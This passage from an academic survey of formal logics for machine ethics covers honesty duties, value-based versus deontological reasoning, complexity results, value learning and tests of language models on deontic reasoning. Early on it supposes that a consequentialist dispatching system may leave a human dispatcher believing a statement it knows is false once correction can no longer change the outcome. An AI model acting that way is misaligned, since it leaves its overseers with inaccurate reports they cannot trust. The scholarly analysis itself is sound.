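Icard and colleagues assume a single decision-maker and do not represent an intention to deceive. They count a statement as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, and they treat anything absent from the speaker's beliefs as false. A system that merely guesses where the workers are therefore counts as lying.

An honest statement may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the system tells a human dispatcher that the side track is empty, and a camera then shows someone standing on it. In *Honest but Wrong* (2026), Icard, Bourgne and colleagues prove that a duty not to lie never requires a retraction in such a case. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed when making it, so an honest mistake never becomes a lie. They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*, which a speaker violates by not retracting a statement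 that the speaker no longer believes but thinks the hearer still finds credible.

Their example is a legal assistant that tells a client the deadline for an appeal is 30 days and then learns that it is 15. Persistent honesty and consequentialism both require a correction while the client can still meet the deadline, but only persistent honesty requires one after it has passed. Likewise, if the dispatcher has already diverted the trolley and nothing can stop it, a consequentialist system may let the dispatcher keep believing that the track was empty.

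### Is a logic that starts from values biased towards consequentialism?

Lorini aligns his account of evaluation with pluralistic consequentialism, in which an agent judges how good an option is by weighing several distinct values. Deontologists object that some acts are wrong even if they lead to the best outcome. Requiring an agent to rank outcomes and then aim for the best seems to rule out this deontological position.

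The usual reply is that constraints can be written as values. A world in Lorini's logic includes what the agent does, so one of the agent's values can be that it never diverts a trolley onto anyone. Values of the form "φ never happens" are standard in Grandi and colleagues' planning model and in Parker and colleagues' work on responsibility.

Under the inclusion criterion, the two outcomes remain incomparable after this value is added, because leaving the trolley alone satisfies one more value but diverting it still satisfies the value of saving the five. The constraint determines the choice only if it has priority over the other values. The system then leaves the trolley alone however many people are on the main track, as a strict deontologist would want. So a logic that starts from values can yield deontological verdicts, but only if the designer adds this priority.

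Some constraints forbid an agent from committing one violation even to prevent itself from committing more, and these are harder to capture. Suppose the system knows that unless it diverts one trolley onto a person today, it will divert five onto people tomorrow. "Never divert a trolley onto anyone" is false either way, so this value does not distinguish the options, and the lower-priority value of saving lives favours diverting today. Many deontologists would say that the system must not divert today, whatever it will do tomorrow. A designer could rank "do not divert today" above "do not divert tomorrow", but would have to change the ranking every day.

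Other constraints need operators that the Logic of Evaluation lacks. "Never use anyone's death as a means" requires an operator for causes, and "never intend a death" requires one for intentions. With these operators, a designer could add both constraints to the list of values. Much of the apparent bias therefore comes from the logic's limited vocabulary rather than its use of values.

Deontologists could still object to the explanation. If the system leaves the trolley alone because of a high-priority value, the logic ranks the outcome with five deaths as the better one. A deontologist can refuse to divert the trolley while accepting that five deaths are worse than one. The axiological thesis, which van Fraassen attacked, leaves out this possibility. To represent it, a logic needs a separate operator for what is forbidden, so that the ranking of outcomes does not have to express every moral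 judgement.

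## Can an artificial agent use such a logic in practice?

Each operator that a designer adds to a logic lets it express more situations, but a computer then has to reason with that operator. In *model checking*, the computer receives a model and a formula and works out whether the formula is true at a given world, as we did by hand for the ventilator case. In *satisfiability checking*, it receives only a formula and works out whether the formula is true at some world of some model.

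Satisfiability checking would let a designer test a specification before building the agent. Suppose a hospital specifies that its triage agent values saving A, values saving B, knows that it cannot save both, and always considers an ideal world possible. No model satisfies this specification, because value consistency rules out dilemmas, so a satisfiability checker would report the contradiction. The checker could also test whether a formula is valid, since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

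### How hard is the Logic of Evaluation to compute with?

Model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model if the model lists its worlds one by one. The computer starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards. For K it looks through the information set, for [⪯] it compares the values that two worlds satisfy, and for V it looks for a truth set on the agent's list. But the model may be enormous, since thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce over a billion worlds. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a model of the card game Hanabi, with four players holding five cards each from a set of 50, needs 5.5 × 10²³ worlds.

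Lorini expects that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is satisfiable, but leaves the proof for later work. He plans to use filtration, which merges worlds that agree on every part of the formula, to show that any satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size. A program could guess that model and check it, which would put the problem in the class NEXPTIME. He conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that a computer can solve it in exponential time and that no other problem solvable in exponential time is harder.

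Lorini is certain of the hardness half of this conjecture. An agent ranks only the worlds inside its information set, so K covers every world that [⪯] can reach. Adding such a "universal" operator to a logic with several independent modal operators makes satisfiability checking EXPTIME-hard.

There is a gap in this argument. Kᵢ covers the worlds that agent i's own ranking can reach, but another agent's ranking may lead out of i's information set. So Kᵢ is universal for only one betterness operator, not for several. With a single agent, polynomial memory is in fact enough, as it is for Grandi and colleagues' planning problems:

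1. By Lorini's result on quasi-models, it is enough to look for a quasi-model. With one agent, a single information set suffices.
2. Formulas that begin with K or V have the same truth value throughout that set. The program tries each assignment of truth values to them in turn, reusing its memory, and replaces every V-formula with "true" or "false".
3. The conditions on quasi-models become requirements without V. For example, if Vφ is true, then K(φ → [⪯]φ) must hold, and if Vψ is false, φ and ψ must differ at some world. The conditions on ideal worlds translate in the same way.
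4. The program then searches for suitable worlds. Because betterness is transitive, a formula [⪯]φ that is true at one world stays true at every world at least as good. The set of such formulas can therefore grow only a limited number of times along any upward path, and the program can search one path at a time.

Satisfiability for one agent is therefore not EXPTIME-hard, unless every problem solvable in exponential time can also be solved with polynomial memory, which few complexity theorists believe. Neither the proof nor Lorini's argument settles the case of several agents. Known algorithms for problems of this kind still take exponential time in the worst case.

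A working agent often needs less than the full modal logic. If it stores what it knows and values as formulas of propositional logic, it can compare two outcomes by checking which values each satisfies. To look for an improvement on a given outcome, it can use a propositional satisfiability solver to search for one that fits the known facts, satisfies every value the current outcome does, and satisfies at least one more. Each improvement adds at least one value, so an agent with ten values that starts from any possible outcome needs at most ten searches to reach a best alternative.

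### Computing attitudes from a list of formulas

De Lima and colleagues compute an agent's attitudes from its base, which avoids listing worlds. Besides desires, the base can contain aversions, which are entries of the form α → bad ("if α, the agent gets a punishment"). An agent is *motivated* by φ if φ attracts but does not repel it, *demotivated* if φ repels but does not attract it, *ambivalent* if φ does both, and *indifferent* if φ does neither. It prefers φ to ψ if it is motivated by φ but not by ψ, or demotivated by ψ but not by φ.

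In one example, Bob's mother wants him to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying is tiring and that being tired is bad, so he prefers not to tidy. His mother can threaten to take away television, promise him crêpes, or persuade him that tidying need not be tiring. Any one of these only removes his preference for not tidying, but any two together make him prefer to tidy.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete in this framework. The computer receives the agents' bases and a finite vocabulary instead of a list of worlds, and translates the question into a formula with "for all" and "there is" over true-or-false variables. De Lima and colleagues implemented this for the part of the language without belief change, and timed it on a version with many children, each of whom would rather have help than tidy alone. A laptop gave these results:

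| Children | Basic sentences | Possible states | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2¹⁸ | 0.07 |
| 10 | 60 | 2¹⁸⁰ | 0.19 |
| 20 | 120 | 2³⁶⁰ | 0.57 |
| 40 | 240 | 2⁷²⁰ | 2.38 |
| 60 | 360 | 2¹⁰⁸⁰ | 5.67 |

The gain is real, since no computer could list 2¹⁰⁸⁰ states. But the test uses one simple formula and only four entries per child, and the framework covers beliefs and desires rather than knowledge and moral values.

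Its notion of preference is also too coarse for triage. By definition it has only three levels, with motivating options at the top, demotivating ones at the bottom, and everything else in between. Suppose an agent with three patients desires each one's survival and is averse to each one's death. The agent is ambivalent about both saving two patients and saving one, so it has no preference between them, even when the one is among the two. In that case, the inclusion criterion ranks saving two higher. A designer could keep the explicit base and use that criterion to compare outcomes.

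### Learning values from comparisons and behaviour

People may disagree about what a value such as sustainability means in a particular setting and how much it matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for learning both. The method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone understands them in roughly the same way.

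The method first learns what each value means by training a neural network to score each action in each situation. The training data are pairs of action sequences, each labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. The method then infers how much weight a particular agent gives each value, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would make the agent's observed behaviour optimal.

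For example, a short route through a city might score −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still prefers the motorway, because its weighted total is −5.4 and the short route's is −5.6. If each value means "choose the route with the higher score", the inclusion criterion leaves the two routes incomparable.

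Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives even at great risk. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network. The simulated agents acted on known weights, which allowed a direct comparison with the inferred ones:

| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
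| Pairs compared | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct preferences, with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Correct preferences, with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Largest error in a weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The large error comes from a driver who gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, respectively. Both sets of weights produce the same routes because faster roads also use less fuel, so the driver's choices cannot show whether speed or fuel use matters. If the driver switched to a car that did not use less fuel on faster roads, the inferred weights could predict a concern for fuel that the driver does not have.

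Lorini's logic has the same problem, since agents with different lists of values can rank outcomes in the same way. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of an agent's ranking than of the values that produce it.

The accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions. The program inferred weights from each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its choices. The method assumes that people add up weighted values, which the simulated agents did but real people may not. It also produces numbers, so a designer who wanted formulas would have to choose thresholds, such as "the journey uses less than five litres of fuel".

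### Tests with language models and learning agents

Three studies from 2026 test other things an ethical agent would need, but none uses a logic with operators for values and knowledge.

#### Choosing a logic for checking explanations

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) combined language models with Isabelle/HOL, the program that Parent and Benzmüller used. Each of their 103 cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. A language model translates all three into formulas, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

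They compared first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation, with three deontic logics. One was KD, the standard deontic logic with axiom D. The other two have conditional obligations: DDLE ranks worlds from best to worst, and a system by Carmo and Jones also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen after a violation. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a valid explanation, first for GPT-4o and then for DeepSeek-V1:

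| Logic | All 103 cases | 47 bioethics cases | 10 common-sense cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40%, 43% | 13%, 15% | 80%, 90% |
| KD | 78%, 77% | 77%, 68% | 50%, 70% |
| DDLE | 51%, 60% | 38%, 53% | 60%, 70% |
| Carmo and Jones | 75%, 61% | 83%, 66% | 50%, 40% |

Both language models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the differences between logics are more informative than the rates. KD cannot describe a conflict of obligations without contradiction, but it does well in bioethics, where Farjami and colleagues wrote the cases of conflict so that something resolves them, such as an exception or the greater weight of one reason. The ventilator case, in which nothing favours either patient, would be a harder test.

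The validity of an explanation may also depend on a new moral premise. In one case, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Only the Carmo and Jones system led to a valid explanation, after the language model added the premise that the duty to treat takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This premise decides the case, and Isabelle can check that the conclusion follows from it but not that the premise is morally right.

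#### Looking for contradictions between answers

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used modal and deontic logic to look for contradictions between a model's own answers. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three differently worded questions in the spirit of deontology, three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. They put these 36 prompts to three small open models. Gemini-based AI agents and human annotators together translated the answers into formulas, and the researchers compared the answers within each group of three.

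Under the deontological prompts, 9 of 36 pairs of answers conflicted, compared with 7 of 36 under the utilitarian prompts. The highest rate was 78% (7 of 9 pairs), in a scenario where a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child lies to comfort her.

However, the questions in a group differ in more than wording. One question about the lie is whether deceiving the mother is morally correct, and another is whether telling her the truth is. In a scenario about library funding, one utilitarian question states that supporting small branches does the most good, and another states that it reduces total use. A consistent utilitarian would answer these two differently.

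Some of the "conflicts" are not contradictions either. In the main example, one answer makes moral correctness depend on motives and consequences, and the other on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. Both formulas can be true in the same model, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as a conflict because one condition is descriptive and the other normative. The 78% therefore partly reflects how they framed the questions and counted conflicts.

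#### Training agents on ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that learn by trial and error in 98 grid-world versions of the trolley problem. Each norm is labelled "prescribed" or "prohibited" and has a unique rank. An agent's overall score is a weighted average in which even a small improvement on one norm outweighs all lower-ranked norms combined.

In one scenario, the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley, or push a bystander in front of it. Suppose the first norm forbids personally causing harm and the second requires minimising deaths. With Rosen and colleagues' weights of 200 and 1, the scores are:

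| Action | Deaths | Personal harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | No | 0.995 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | No | 0.997 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | Yes | 0.004 |

The order is right for this ranking of norms, but saving two lives adds only 0.002. An average score can therefore hide how often an agent lets people die needlessly, so the separate scores that Rosen and colleagues also report for each norm are more useful.

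In the switch case, where diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.037, and one that acted at random scored 0.297. Constrained Policy Optimisation, a method that limits the moral cost an agent may incur, scored 0.890. Subtracting the moral cost from the reward scored 0.935, and this method was the best in every scenario reported. The constrained method was less reliable, and in one scenario where the agent could sacrifice itself, it scored 0.849, below the random agent's 0.955.

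Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot properly represent tragic dilemmas between norms of equal force, because every norm needs its own rank. In the ventilator case, a designer would have to rank one patient's life above the other's.

### One architecture for norms and values

In November 2026, *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* proposed an architecture in which norms determine which actions are acceptable in each state and the agent chooses the acceptable action that scores highest on its values. The designer must also decide whether the system accepts actions that no norm mentions (a permissive system) or rejects them (a restrictive one).

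The architecture gives other ethical theories a role too. Consequentialist evaluation works like a control system that corrects itself after observing results, though these may arrive late. Deontic rules concern the conduct itself, so others can check compliance at once. Virtue ethics coordinates an agent's different roles, and contractualism concerns whether people accept the rules that govern them. The formal part is deliberately only a sketch and leaves open how to implement these ideas.

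If no action is acceptable, the program has found an unresolved conflict. For example, a hospital might adopt a norm against withholding a ventilator from any patient who needs one. With two patients and one ventilator, every action breaks the norm, and the program could refer the decision to a doctor. If the hospital instead treats each life as a value to promote, the program picks the action with the highest score and no one notices the dilemma.

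The sketch evaluates actions in a known state, but an agent may not know which state it is in. Suppose one of two levers stops a trolley and the other speeds it up, and the norms forbid both speeding it up and doing nothing. In either state, one lever is acceptable, but an agent that cannot tell the levers apart does not know which one. A knowledge operator would distinguish this agent from one that has no acceptable action.

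### Is translation the hard part?

All these systems need a description of the situation in symbols or numbers, and one objection is that producing it is the real difficulty. Someone has to decide that p and q are the relevant facts and that each patient's survival is a value, and those decisions involve most of the ethical judgement. The same problem affects HERA, in which the verdict on pushing someone in front of a trolley can depend on how the modeller writes the causal equations.

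The studies of language models support the objection. In Farjami and colleagues' tests, syntax error rates ranged from 1.9% for GPT-4o with KD to 19.4% for DeepSeek-V1 with the Carmo and Jones system. A program can detect these errors, but a grammatical formula may still misstate the situation. Nokhiz and colleagues' main example shows that people can draw the wrong conclusion even from correctly written formulas.

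Defenders of explicit formulas reply that other people can inspect and check them. For example, a small counterexample is enough to expose the mistake in Lorini's formula about the two robots. Finding and correcting a similar mistake in the weights of a neural network would be much harder. People who cannot read formulas can still judge their consequences. A doctor who learns that a program may rationally choose to save neither patient will know something is wrong.

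This reply is more convincing for values than for facts. A hospital has few values, they change slowly, and a committee can examine their consequences before anyone uses the program. The facts differ for every patient, and the program may have to act before anyone can check them. Checking also rarely reveals omissions. If nobody records the spare ventilator in the corridor, the program will conclude, without contradiction, that it cannot save both patients.

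Errors in the facts are especially damaging in a logic of knowledge, which assumes that whatever the agent knows is true. If a language model translates each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that twenty facts are all correct is only 36%. A single false "fact" can remove the best outcome from the information set, so the agent never considers it. A designer could let only verified facts, such as the number of free ventilators in a reliable database, rule out outcomes. But this leaves more remote possibilities in the information set, such as the trolley derailing harmlessly, and the inclusion criterion cannot discount them.
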